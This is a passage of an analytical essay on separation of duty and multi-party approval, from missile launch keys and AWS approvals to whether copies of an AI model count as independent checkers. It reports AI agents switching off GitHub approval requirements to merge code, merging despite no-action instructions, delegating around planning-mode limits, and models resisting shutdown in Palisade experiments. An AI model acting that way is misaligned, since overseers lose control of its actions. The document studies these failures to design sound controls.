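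The third form is maker and checker, also called "four eyes", in which one person proposes an act and another confirms it. Banks commonly handle transactions this way. Kraken's *Policies, approvals, and governance*, which describes the controls on accounts at a cryptocurrency exchange, adds that members can't approve their own requests and that any single approver can reject a request. This form overlaps with separation of duty, since the same software provides a two-step separation if a company treats entering and confirming a payment as two steps, or a two-person rule if it treats them as one act. Maker and checker differs from the other forms in that the checker sees the maker's answer before working out their own.

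### Launching a Minuteman missile

The Minuteman III is the United States' land-based nuclear missile. Two officers share each shift in an underground launch control center. When a launch order arrives, they open a safe, take out a sealed authenticator and compare its code with the code in the order. If the codes match, each officer puts a launch key into a switch, and they turn the keys at the same time. Each detail blocks a particular way for one officer to act alone:

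| Detail | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one | One officer getting at the authenticators alone |
| Both officers compare the codes | One officer misreading the order or lying about it |
| Each officer has one launch key | One officer launching with their own key |
| They must turn the keys together | One officer turning a key, then taking the other key and turning that |
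| The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both | One officer with both keys turning one with each hand |

The last two details work only together. An officer who had stolen the second key could easily turn both at once if the switches were side by side, or walk from one switch to the other if the keys didn't have to turn together. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes a description of the same arrangement for the Titan II, an older missile.

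The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers to authenticate the order before either sends a launch command. One officer at a time may sleep on duty, but both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act while the authenticator container is unlocked, the blast door is unsecured, or most kinds of visitor are in the room.

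Two officers could still agree to launch without an order, so the design involves other crews. At least two launch control centers normally monitor each missile, and each can block a launch. If only one center sends a launch command, a timer gives the others at least 30 minutes to notice and stop it. If none of them does, the launch apparently goes ahead, presumably so that the missiles remain usable after an attack has destroyed the other centers.

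All of these precautions concern whether the order is genuine. The president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, so no second person has to agree that the order is wise.

### Any k out of n

A rule that needs both Bob and Dana stops all payments when either is ill. The usual remedy is to name $n$ possible approvers and require any $k$ of them. If $E$ is the set of eligible approvers and $H$ is the history, the software may carry out an act on object $o$ when

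$$|\{\,u \in E : (u, \text{approve}, o) \in H\,\}| \geq k.$$

The condition counts people, so a second click by Bob adds nothing. Passing a false request takes $k$ dishonest or careless approvers, and an honest request stalls once $n-k+1$ of them are away:

| Rule | Approvers needed to pass a false request | Absences that stall an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

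Spare approvers make it easier for errors to get through, which the table doesn't show. Suppose each approver overlooks a wrong amount 30% of the time, independently of the others. Under a 2-of-2 rule, the wrong amount gets through 9% of the time. If the company adds a third approver but still requires only two approvals, and all three vote, it gets through about 22% of the time, because any two approvers who overlook it are enough. Kraken's rule that one approver can reject a request reduces this problem, provided that an approver who notices the error votes before the threshold is reached.

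### Multi-party approval in the cloud

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a $k$-of-$n$ rule as a product that covers a short list of dangerous operations. According to AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?*, these include opening access to an isolated backup vault and importing the root certificates that a customer's payment keys depend on.

In AWS's *Multi-party approval* (2025), an administrator invites at least three people from the organization's user directory to join an approval team and sets an approval threshold of at least two. The team becomes active only if everyone accepts. After that, the administrator can't replace an approver or lower the threshold without the team's approval, which stops one person from changing the rule to get around it.

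A protected request then goes through these steps:

1. The software checks that the requester has permission for the operation. Approval comes on top of ordinary permissions and doesn't replace them.
2. It suspends the operation and emails the approvers, who can see who is asking, for what, from which account and with what comments.
3. Each approver approves or rejects the request.
4. When the threshold is met, the software carries out the operation at once, provided that the requester still has permission.

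The request expires after 24 hours, and AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* states that silence counts as rejection. This is the reverse of the missile timer, and it suits backups, where a day's delay does less harm than an unwanted operation. AWS advises against using the product for operations that can't wait.

Over time, an approval team can also end up with too few members who respond to requests. AWS classes an approver as inactive after two unanswered requests, and AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) introduced test requests that show whether approvers are reachable. These tests identify people who don't respond, but they wouldn't identify someone who approves everything within seconds.

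### Approvals that should not count

Two approvals on record may still come from one person. The AWS guide warned that an administrator of the user directory could change approvers' passwords and assume their identities, and recommended keeping the identities with an outside provider. In February, AWS (2026) began requiring approvers to enter a six-digit code, sent by email and valid for ten minutes, to cast a vote. An administrator who has only reset Dana's password can no longer vote as Dana, though one who can also read her email presumably still could.

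An approval may also predate the final content, as when Ann raises the amount on V1 after Bob has approved it. Nash and Poland's reset cancels such an approval. The U.S. Air Force has a similar rule for simulated missile launch tests. Before the test, a two-person team that didn't prepare the missile must inspect it and confirm, among other things, that the preparers disconnected the first-stage ignition cable. If anyone enters the launch tube after this inspection, the Air Force requires a new one.

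Finally, someone may use an approval twice. If the software checks only that "pay $4,900 to this supplier" has two approvals, Ann can submit the same payment again next week and the old approvals will cover it. AWS avoids this by opening a separate approval session for each request and running the operation as soon as the session succeeds, so no approval is left to reuse.

A sound condition therefore needs more detail than the first one. Let $(p, \text{approve}, r, v)$ mean that login $p$ approved version $v$ of request $r$, and let $\text{person}(p)$ be the human behind the login. If $v$ is the current version, the software should carry out $r$ only if it has not done so before and

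$$\big|\,\{\,\text{person}(p) : (p, \text{approve}, r, v) \in H\,\} \cap E\,\big| \geq k,$$

where $E$ leaves out whoever made the request.

### The second person who doesn't look

Even a correct count shows only that two people approved, not that the second one examined anything. Most of the evidence on whether second approvers examine what they approve comes from hospitals, where two nurses often check a drug before giving it to a patient.

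*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports on a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them. The nurses complied almost every time, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second. There was no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors when the policy required it, but errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check. That may be because a nurse who asks for help wants the answer, although the study was observational and the doses may have differed in other ways.

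Even when two people check independently, they catch fewer errors than one might hope. In a randomized trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave simulated doses, some with planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 78%. If each nurse in a pair had caught 66% and their misses had been statistically independent, the pair would have caught about 89%. The gain came entirely from experienced nurses. Nurses with less than five years' experience did no better in pairs, and they caught fewer errors as the first checker of a pair than when they checked alone. *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article in Hospital + Healthcare by researchers behind the trial, describes such a decline as social loafing, in which people unconsciously make less effort in a group.

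Other results vary widely. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of thirteen studies, found insufficient evidence that two checkers are better than one. ECRI, a patient safety organization, lists one simulation in which second nurses using a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, but 80% when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity. How the second person checks seems to matter at least as much as having a second person.

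*Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists likely reasons for the failures: the check becomes a habit, the second person defers to the first, and each relies on the other. One hospital safety officer in the survey thought that nurses often ask a colleague to check "this morphine" when they should ask what the drug is. A payment screen that shows Dana the amount Ann entered, with an "approve" button underneath, primes her to agree in the same way. The check would probably work better if Dana had to type the amount from the invoice herself.

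One reply is that the rule deters deliberate abuse even if it catches few mistakes. Hospitals also use double checks to keep staff from diverting drugs such as opioids, and all 82 hospital policies that Halligan and colleagues analyzed require them for at least some controlled drugs. The nursing studies counted errors, not thefts, so they didn't test whether double checks deter diversion. The reply is plausible when both people are present, since a nurse who wanted to pocket morphine would have to do it in front of a colleague who might notice even without checking the dose. It is weaker for approvals on a screen. Dana never sees Ann at work, so she deters Ann only as long as Ann thinks Dana might read the voucher, and Ann has little reason to think that after watching Dana approve thirty vouchers within seconds.

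## What makes two parties distinct, and whether copies of a model qualify

Dana has her own name, login and job, but if she approves vouchers without reading them, she adds little to Ann's work. The company asks for a second person because one usually brings several useful qualities at once, and with human staff it rarely has to say which it wants. Copies of a language model can have some of these qualities without the others, so the company has to consider each one separately.

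### Five tests

The parties need separate identities because the software that enforces a separation rule compares the names in the history. An auditor who finds a false voucher months later needs the same names to work out who prepared it and who approved it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a method for measuring who can do what in systems of AI agents, allows a principal to be either a human or a model, as long as the system can attribute contributions to that principal individually.

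Two parties need separate authority as well as separate names, because otherwise one could finish the task without the other. Chen and colleagues look for groups that can bring about an outcome but could no longer do so if any member left. If one agent can prepare vouchers and issue checks and another can only approve, the only such group that can pay V1 contains both agents. This is called authority separation. If the company gives both agents all three permissions, each agent forms such a group alone, which is called authority replication. Chen and colleagues found replication in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, where an agent started by the main agent has as much authority as the main agent.

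Deterrence requires separate interests and liability. Bob has a reason to refuse Ann's scheme if he could lose his job over a fraud that mostly benefits her. Catching errors requires separate judgment, because Bob has to notice what Ann missed.

The remaining test is separate exposure, meaning that no single lie or act of tampering should reach both parties. If Bob and Carol both rely on the same forged delivery note, the forger gets past two honest people without recruiting either. Separate judgment doesn't guarantee separate exposure, since two people who think very differently can believe the same document. Separate exposure matters for error as well as fraud, because everyone who checks a corrupted record sees the same wrong figure.

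### Human pairs that pass some tests and fail others

| Pair | Identity | Authority | Interests | Judgment | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and her second account, Anna | Pass | Pass on paper | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Ann and her husband | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Two employees of one boss | Pass | Pass | Doubtful | Pass | Fail |
| Two auditors trained alike | Pass | Pass | Pass | Doubtful | Pass |

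Ann's two accounts pass only the tests that software can run on accounts. Each account lacks some permission, but Ann has all of them.

Ann's husband is a good check on her typing but a poor one on her honesty, so a company that only wanted to catch typing errors could accept the spouses. The two auditors gain nothing by covering for each other, so a company that only wanted deterrence could accept them. But if their course left out some kind of fraud, both may overlook it.

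Whether the two employees count as separate parties depends on who is cheating. The pair is a good safeguard against fraud by either employee, because the other has a job to protect and may report it. It is a poor safeguard against fraud by their boss, because both have the same reason to obey him and he could mislead both with one false explanation.

### The argument that copies are one party

Now replace Ann, Bob and Carol with three instances of one model. The case for counting them as a single party goes like this:

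1. Separation deters fraud because a cheat has to recruit an accomplice, who may refuse or report the plan.
2. People refuse or report because they have stakes of their own, such as a job or a clean record.
3. Instances with the same weights have no stakes separate from one another's.
4. Adding another instance to a scheme therefore adds no such risk, so for the purpose of deterrence the instances are one party.

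The first premise is Simon and Zurko's account of the rule's purpose. The third premise is less certain than it looks because, although an instance has no salary or pension, Arbel and colleagues argue that what matters for sanctions is whether AI systems share goals.

They illustrate this with identical twins. If each twin cares only about herself, the law should treat them as two agents and punish the one who did wrong. If each is satisfied when either gets what she wants, punishing one leaves both content, and the innocent twin may confess so that the other can carry on. The law then has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

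Copies of a model could resemble either pair. Some goals are *indexical*, meaning that the agent must achieve them itself. Somebody who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a model trained to be helpful may similarly want to do the helping itself. Its copies would then have separate goals even though their weights are identical.

There is a little evidence on whether models care about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research that tested whether models would interfere with their own shutdown. Models that already resisted did so more when the researchers added that the computer held the model's only copy and that the model would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, which would make copies more like the twins who count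 as one party. But the added sentence also made the shutdown sound more serious, and a model might respond to that without having any attitude to its copies.

Even separate goals wouldn't be enough for deterrence, because a penalty also has to reach whoever did wrong. An instance that stops running when V1 is filed won't be there when the auditors arrive. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, which people would own and AIs would run. It would hold the money and computing power that its AIs need for their goals, so a court could take those away as a penalty. But moving the voucher office into such a corporation wouldn't make its three copies separate parties, because they would still have a common stake.

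The second premise also needs to change. A security camera deters theft even though it has nothing to lose, and a very honest Bob might report Ann even if nobody could punish him. The chance that somebody will refuse or report her deters Ann, whatever that person's reason. The argument works better if the premise is that whatever leads one copy to take part in a fraud is likely to lead the others to go along with it.

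On this version, as with the two employees, the protection depends on where the fraud starts. Suppose Ann is human and an agent that she can't instruct approves her vouchers. The agent may well refuse and report her, so it can deter her even though it has nothing at stake. But if the fraud starts with the preparing agent, or with someone who writes the instructions for all three, the other copies offer much less protection. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an industry analysis that makes a similar point, that humans can't approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other".

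### Errors, roles and refusals

The argument applies only to deterrence. A calculator can show that the total on Ann's voucher is wrong without having any stake in the voucher, and a copy of a model might catch a mistake in the same way.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested AI agents with several kinds of checks. Agents checked by both fixed rules and a model made fewer high-severity errors than agents limited only by permissions. The reduction was between 5.0 and 7.3 percentage points, depending on which agent the analysis left out, and some of it may have come from the rules. In one arrangement, Gemma-4-31B served as both agent and checker. Replacing the checker with Claude Sonnet 5.5, from another developer, changed the rate of high-severity errors by −2.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −10.0 to 5.9. That interval includes a large reduction, no change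 and an increase. Sonnet was also the larger model, so even a clear improvement could have come from its size rather than from its being a different model.

A company can also give each instance different information, instructions and authority. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) lists four ways in which a reviewing model can be independent of the one whose work it reviews:

- It has no access to the conversation that produced the work.
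- It has no memory of earlier rounds of review.
- It isn't subordinate to the model it reviews, which might make it deferential.
- It is a different model.

Only the last requires different weights. The paper also considers giving the reviewer only the finished work, without the original request. That might stop the reviewer from accepting the request's assumptions, but it would be a mistake for vouchers, because an approver who sees a voucher for $9,400 but not the invoice for $4,900 can't find the error.

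Differences in authority are easier to rely on because they don't depend on how a model reasons. In *L3M*, the agent that runs a piece of software cannot change it, and receives it with a digest, a short code computed from the software's exact contents. An agent can grant permissions to agents it starts, but never to itself. Even if two copies would reason identically about a harmful action, neither can carry it out alone.

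They could still carry it out together if the second agrees to whatever the first proposes. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the second agent mostly agreed. Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its office, and later added another agent on the same model as its manager. The manager had its own role and instructions, and had to approve the shopkeeper's financial decisions.

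After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up all the income from a sale. When an employee proposed buying onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent saw a problem, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

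Anthropic wrote that the manager, unsurprisingly, shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, since both ran on the same model. That explanation is plausible, but the shop never had a manager running on another developer's model for comparison. Anthropic also suspected that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which other developers do too. Many human managers wouldn't have known about the onion law either.

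The manager did deny more than a hundred requests, so a copy can refuse another copy. Identical instances with identical instructions may also disagree about a voucher, because a model's answers vary between runs. When Jing gave three models the same cases repeatedly, at a setting meant to minimize randomness, repeated runs of a case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time.

This disagreement is less useful than it would be between people. If Bob refuses Ann's false voucher, he remembers it, and she can't take the voucher to another Bob who has never heard of it. Someone who controls the agents can start a new instance and ask again. If each instance approves a false voucher with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one approval in $n$ attempts is

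$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an instance approves a false voucher with probability $p = 0.1$, it stops 90% of them on a single attempt, but a requester who can try twenty times will get at least one approval about 88% of the time, assuming the answers are independent. Real answers wouldn't be fully independent, since copies may all refuse an obviously false voucher. But a refusal deters much better if it is final and is reported to somebody the requester doesn't control.

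### Choosing at random from identical candidates

Clark and Wilson proposed choosing the people for each step at random to counter collusion. In Simon and Zurko's summary, a proposed collusion is then "only safe by chance". Suppose the company has twenty supervisors and Ann has an agreement with one of them. If she can choose who approves V1, she will choose her accomplice. If the software chooses a supervisor at random, her accomplice gets V1 only one time in twenty, and otherwise it goes to someone who may report her. If $c$ of $n$ supervisors would pass the voucher, it gets through with probability $c/n$.

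The draw helps because the supervisors differ and Ann can't safely find out how. Approaching all twenty would be far more dangerous than approaching one. If the pool instead contains twenty copies of one model with the same instructions, and they always reach the same decision, $c$ is either 0 or 20 and the draw changes nothing. If the copies' decisions vary between runs, each copy passes the voucher with the same probability $p$, so the voucher gets through with probability $p$ whichever copy the software picks.

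Asking around is also much less risky for Ann. She can learn how the approver tends to respond from any copy she has access to, and that copy can't warn the others unless somebody has connected them. Including models from several developers, or some people, would restore some of the uncertainty, but only to the extent that they would decide differently.

### When programs make the decisions

In 1990, Sandhu considered a version of this problem in which programs make the decisions themselves. In his example, an approval program decides whether the company should issue a check, perhaps by verifying that a vendor has delivered on a purchase order.

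He cited and rejected the view in Weber's 1988 textbook *EDP Auditing* that one program could do all three steps if its programmer didn't also operate it. The view makes some sense, because a program of that period had no motives of its own. The obvious danger was a programmer who planted a false payment and then ran the program to collect it.

Sandhu moved the separation to the people who write, maintain and install the programs, so that no one programmer could modify all three programs. Read literally, this rule lets one programmer modify two of them, which is the same weakness that history-based separation has. Requiring a different programmer for each program would be closer to his rule for vouchers.

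He gave no further argument, but one is easy to supply. Suppose Ann writes a single program for the whole task, including a line that pays a supplier who doesn't exist, and Bob runs it every evening. Bob satisfies the textbook's condition, but he has no reason to read the code, so he unknowingly carries out the fraud and Ann needs no accomplice. If a colleague had written the approval program, it would check Ann's false voucher against delivery records she can't alter. She would have to persuade the colleague to change the program, which brings back the risk of refusal.

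If the company used three copies of one model, it could assign a different programmer to each copy's instructions and tools, but anyone able to alter the shared weights could change how all three treat a certain kind of voucher. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of AI agents, assumes that model providers are honest. If that assumption fails and one compromised model serves every redundant checker, the correlation between their results approaches 1, and the additional checkers no longer improve detection. The paper proposes using models from several providers to address this, but does not estimate how likely the assumption is to fail.

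Defenders of a single model could reply that the standard is impossible to meet in full. Sandhu's three programs might well have run on one operating system, and whoever wrote it could have interfered with all of them. But an operating system isn't normally used to decide whether to approve a voucher, while an agent's weights determine much of what it decides, and deciding is the part of the work that Sandhu wanted to divide. A better reply is that a model developer is an organization and can divide its own work so that no one employee can alter the weights alone, though a customer would need some way to verify this.

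Another way to meet his standard is to take the final decision away from the model. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), a reference design for companies that use agents, the agents only propose actions, and a policy engine with fixed rules accepts or rejects them. One person drafts the rules, two others must sign them, and the agents can't edit them. This puts the separation where Sandhu put it, among the people who control the programs.

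### Seven candidates for the second party

Suppose an agent prepares V1 and the company needs an approver. The table shows how seven candidates do at first glance. The first two use the preparing agent's login, and the other five each have their own login with permission only to approve. A *fine-tuned variant* is a copy whose weights a developer has changed through further training.

| Candidate | Identity | Authority | Interests | Judgment | Exposure |
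|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same conversation, told to change roles | No | No | No | Open | No |
| A fresh instance | No | No | No | Open | Partly |
| An instance with other credentials | Yes | Yes | No | Open | Partly |
| A fine-tuned variant | Yes | Yes | No | Open | Partly |
| Another developer's model | Yes | Yes | No | Open | Mostly |
| A fixed program | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, within its rules | Mostly |
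| A human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they look | Mostly |

Whether models can judge independently of each other is still an open question, because only experiments can show how fairly a model judges its own work and how often two models make the same mistake. A different name or developer doesn't settle the question. *When Does a Second Model Help?* notes that even a model from another developer may have similar training data and make correlated errors.

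A fresh instance of the same model partly passes the exposure test. Misleading text in the first conversation doesn't reach it unless somebody forwards it, but it probably sees the same invoice. It also has the same weights. A fine-tuned variant has different weights, but tampering that happened before the additional training might survive it. Another developer's model doesn't share the weights or inherit the tampering, although a forged invoice could still deceive it.

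The fixed program is the most predictable candidate. Jing's policy gate returns the same decision on an action whichever model proposed it. But it can apply only the rules somebody wrote, and in tests the full system, including the gate, wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. The gate could compare the amount on V1 with the invoice, but it couldn't check whether the forty chairs had arrived unless someone entered that in a record it reads.

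A human passes the exposure test only by looking at more than what the preparing agent supplies. If Bob reads the agent's summary but not the invoice, anything that deceived the agent will probably deceive him too.

The human is also the only candidate with interests of their own. That column would change if the company counted the people who answer for the agents. If Ann answers for the preparing agent and Bob for the approving one, two people could lose their jobs, even if both agents run on the same weights.

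## Attributing an agent's actions to the people behind it

Simon and Zurko grouped each user's logins so that a separation rule applies to the person who holds them. A company can do the same with agents by adding an employee's agents to that employee's group.

Several people can be behind one agent, which complicates the extension. For example, Ann may ask for a voucher from an agent that Dana set up and Carol keeps running. The agent's work then arguably belongs in all three people's groups, whereas a login belongs in only one person's.

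### The overlap rule

For each step $x$ on a voucher, let $R(x)$ be its set of *responsible persons*, the humans to whom the company attributes the step when it checks a separation rule. If a human takes the step, $R(x)$ contains only that human. If an agent takes it, $R(x)$ contains everyone in these positions, who may all be the same person:

- the *requester*, who asked for this piece of work
- the *owner*, who chose the agent's instructions, tools and permissions
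- the *operator*, who runs the agent and can redirect it while it works

Two different steps $x$ and $y$ on the same voucher conflict if

$$R(x) \cap R(y) \neq \varnothing.$$

The software refuses any step that conflicts with an earlier one. It must also refuse a step for which $R(x)$ is empty. The empty set overlaps with nothing, so a step that nobody answers for would otherwise pass every check.

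If no agents are involved, this is the rule in Nash and Poland's label. With agents it can need many more people. Since no two steps may share anybody, a payment takes at least

$$|R(\text{prepare})| + |R(\text{approve})| + |R(\text{issue})|$$

people. That is three if one person is behind each step, and nine if three are.

### Hard cases on one voucher

Suppose Ann, Bob and Dana are all allowed to approve vouchers. Unless the table lists somebody else, the person who uses an agent also owns and operates it.

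| What happens to V1 | Behind the preparation | Behind the approval | Who could approve instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's agent prepares it and Ann approves it | Ann | Ann | Bob or Dana |
| Ann's agent prepares it and her second agent approves it | Ann | Ann | Bob or Dana |
| Dana's shared agent prepares it for Ann and approves it for Bob | Ann, Dana | Bob, Dana | Bob, without the agent |
| Dana's agent prepares it on a schedule and Dana approves it | Dana | Dana | Ann or Bob |
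| Ann's agent has another agent prepare it and Ann approves it | Ann | Ann | Bob or Dana |
| Ann requests it from an agent that Bob configured, and Bob approves it | Ann, Bob | Bob | Dana |

All six conflict, but not for the same reason.

When Ann approves what her own agent prepared, she is both requester and approver. She may still catch errors. Since the agent typed the amount, she could well notice that it entered $9,400 for a $4,900 invoice. But she could also have told the agent to enter a supplier that doesn't exist, and then no one else would be in a position to stop her. The company should encourage her to read the voucher but not count her approval as a second person's.

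If Ann assigns the approval to her second agent, this adds another name to the history but doesn't involve another person, as in the Ann and Anna example. The second agent might catch a typing error, and the company can use it for that as long as a person other than Ann approves.

With the shared agent, different people request the two steps, but the agent's owner, Dana, can influence both. She could add a line to its instructions telling it to accept one supplier's invoices without question. The agent would then prepare and approve her false voucher while Ann and Bob each believed they had made a routine request. If Bob reads the voucher and approves it himself, Dana is behind only one of the steps. This assumes the system records who made each request. If it records only the agent's login, the company has to assume that any of the agent's users could have made the request, which would bar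 both Ann and Bob from approving anything the agent prepared.

A scheduled agent has no requester, so a company that counted only requesters would attribute the agent's actions to no one. The natural choice is whoever created the schedule, because that person decided what the agent would do and when.

If one agent instructs another, everyone behind the first agent's action should also count as being behind the second's. Otherwise Ann could remove her name from a voucher by having her agent start another agent. Delegation can also let an agent get around its own limits. In OpenCode, a coding tool that Chen and colleagues tested, an agent in planning mode can't use the ordinary file editor, but it can delegate to agents that can.

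Ann delegates the approval of V1 if she can tell the approver how to decide. Just asking somebody to approve it is not delegation in this sense, or else she would be behind every approval she requested. This distinction is harder to maintain with agents than with people. Silverlock points out in *The Agent Access Model* that text in the data a model reads can manipulate it, so a note on the voucher might work as an instruction to the agent that is supposed to judge the voucher.

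In the last case, the approver, Bob, also configured the preparing agent. He could have planted a false payment in its instructions. He would also have trouble catching an honest mistake in them. If he wrongly told the agent to add sales tax to every invoice, the voucher will include the tax he expects to see.

When two agents share an operator, whether this undermines separation of duty depends on what the operator can do. Someone who can rewrite the agents' instructions while they run could steer both steps, but someone who can only restart the server could not.

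### Code that GitHub's agent writes

Software teams already deal with these cases. On GitHub, where many of them keep their code, a developer proposes a change as a *pull request*. Other people review it, and somebody then merges it into the shared code. A team can require approval before a merge, and developers can't approve their own pull requests.

GitHub's agent, Copilot, can write the change instead. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the team requires approvals, "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required number", and another reviewer must approve. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation of four coding tools with their providers' terms. They report that the exclusion applies to the person who gave Copilot the task, that GitHub's stated reason is to preserve the expected review controls, and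 that Copilot can't approve or merge the pull request. So in the first hard case, Ann can't be the required approver of a change she asked Copilot to make.

GitHub needs a special rule here because the agent has its own identity. If Ann's agent worked through her login, GitHub would list her as the author, and the ordinary rule would stop her from approving the work. When Copilot is listed as the author, that rule excludes only Copilot, so Ann could approve work she requested. Any company that gives its agents separate identities creates the same loophole and has to close it by barring the requester from approving.

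That requires knowing who the requester was. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that each commit, or saved set of changes, lists Copilot as the author and the human who assigned the task as the co-author, and links to a log of the agent's session. Copilot has also signed its commits since April, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). The signature is evidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since, but not that anyone has read it.

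Other tools attribute the work differently. Farrag and Saber found that Devin, another coding agent, makes commits as a bot, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replies to reviewers under the human's account. Only a label in the text shows that an agent wrote the reply. A rule that compares account names would treat the same kind of work in opposite ways depending on the tool.

Copilot can also run on a schedule or in response to events in the repository, where the team keeps its code. According to *About Copilot automations*, GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to the person who created the automation, who can't approve them. For scheduled runs, this gives the same answer as the table. The rule works less well when someone else triggers the automation. Suppose Ann creates one that attempts a fix whenever somebody reports a problem, and Bob, who has permission to change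 the code, reports one. GitHub attributes the fix to Ann, so the rule doesn't stop Bob from approving it, even though he in effect requested it and could have worded his report to get the change he wanted.

The approver can be an agent too. Since September, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators have been able to count approvals from Copilot's reviewer toward the required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests that Copilot's own agent wrote. If Copilot's approval counted on such a pull request, Ann could request a change that Copilot both wrote and approved. If she also requested the review, she is behind both steps. If the review ran automatically, the person responsible for it is most likely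 the administrator who turned on automatic reviews, who may also have turned on the writing agent.

Policies in Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a checking tool for GitHub, set how many people, or "seats", a change needs, and the author can fill one of them. Two seats therefore guarantee only one person besides the author, and one seat guarantees nobody else. With no seats, a bot's change can go through without any person looking at it. A company that wants two people for every change has to check whether its tool counts only approvers or everybody involved.

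### When agents borrow a person's login

GitHub's rule works because Copilot has its own identity. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a team whose agents had no identities of their own. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a three-engineer startup that builds credit-analysis software. He ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, and they wrote, reviewed, approved and merged code, mostly through his GitHub account.

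From 3 October 2026, GitHub enforced a rule that every change to the main code needed approval from an account other than the author's. Over the next two weeks, the team merged 263 changes, excluding routine bot updates, and all of them had such an approval. For 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also showed signs of an agent's work in the change itself.

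Manji had made some of these decisions himself and had an agent pass them on. He had left others to agents that he told to review the code critically. He kept no record of which were which, and GitHub's record looks the same for both, so nobody can now tell who decided on any of the 71. The engineers' approvals also involved agents. One engineer told him that agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked the agents' findings and made the decision.

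The overlap rule would have allowed all 71 merges. An engineer's account opened each pull request and Manji's account approved it, so different people were behind the two steps. This gives some protection against fraud, provided Manji expects to answer for whatever appears under his name. It doesn't ensure that he looked at the changes, and catching errors may have depended entirely on the agent.

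The borrowed login also let the agents change the approval rule. One afternoon in September, a session switched off the approval requirement for administrators, merged nine changes with its helpers, and then switched the requirement back on. Four days later, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the number ten seconds afterwards. Written instructions gave little protection. In August, Manji's team had told an agent to do research and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, and a technical mechanism fully enforced only three of them.

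Manji proposes giving each kind of agent its own identity, letting only people change the protection settings, and requiring approval from someone on a list that contains only people. He adds that a record of who decided is good evidence only if it comes through a channel that the agent can't use. His team had not yet made these changes. When it does, it will also need a rule like GitHub's that excludes the requester's approval, because Manji will no longer be the listed author of his agents' work, and his own approval of it could count.

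### Tokens that name the agent and the person

An agent proves its identity with a *token*, a digital credential that it presents with each request. Many systems issue tokens under OAuth, a standard that lets people authorize a program to act for them without giving it their passwords. Silverlock wants an agent's token to state, in effect, that this is agent X, acting for person H, to do task T. Compare what the history shows when Ann's agent prepares V1:

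| How the agent identifies itself | Entry in the history | What the software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's own login | Ann | Stop Ann from approving, but not tell her work from the agent's |
| A service account that many people use | payment-agent | Stop the agent from approving, but not identify the requester |
| A delegation token | The agent, acting for Ann | Stop both from approving |

A *service account* is a login for software. Silverlock notes that these accounts suited long-lived programs such as payroll systems, and that they often have broad permissions and keys that administrators rarely change. An agent may need access for only a few minutes. A leaked key would keep working long after that, whereas a token issued for one task can expire when the task ends.

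OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) already provides much of what this attribution needs. It lets a program exchange one token for another with narrower permissions. The new token can identify the current actor in a field called "act", and further "act" fields nested inside it can record earlier actors. If Ann's agent delegates V1 to a second agent, the new token can list the second agent as the current actor, the first as the previous actor, and Ann as the person they both act for. The software can then add Ann to $R(\text{prepare})$ even though she never dealt with the second agent.

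According to Silverlock, these standards work better for a single delegation than for a chain of delegations or an agent acting for several people. If Ann and Bob both instruct a shared agent in one conversation and it then files V1, a token that names only Ann is incomplete. The company could require a separate task, and so a separate token, for each requester.

A token that names the agent and the requester also leaves out the owner. In Silverlock's design, a person writes a *task template* once to define what the agent may do. The log of each action then identifies the template, the requester and the agent. A company that keeps a list of who wrote each template can use it to look up the owner. The systems that enforce the limits produce the log, so it doesn't rely on the model's own account, which an attacker could influence.

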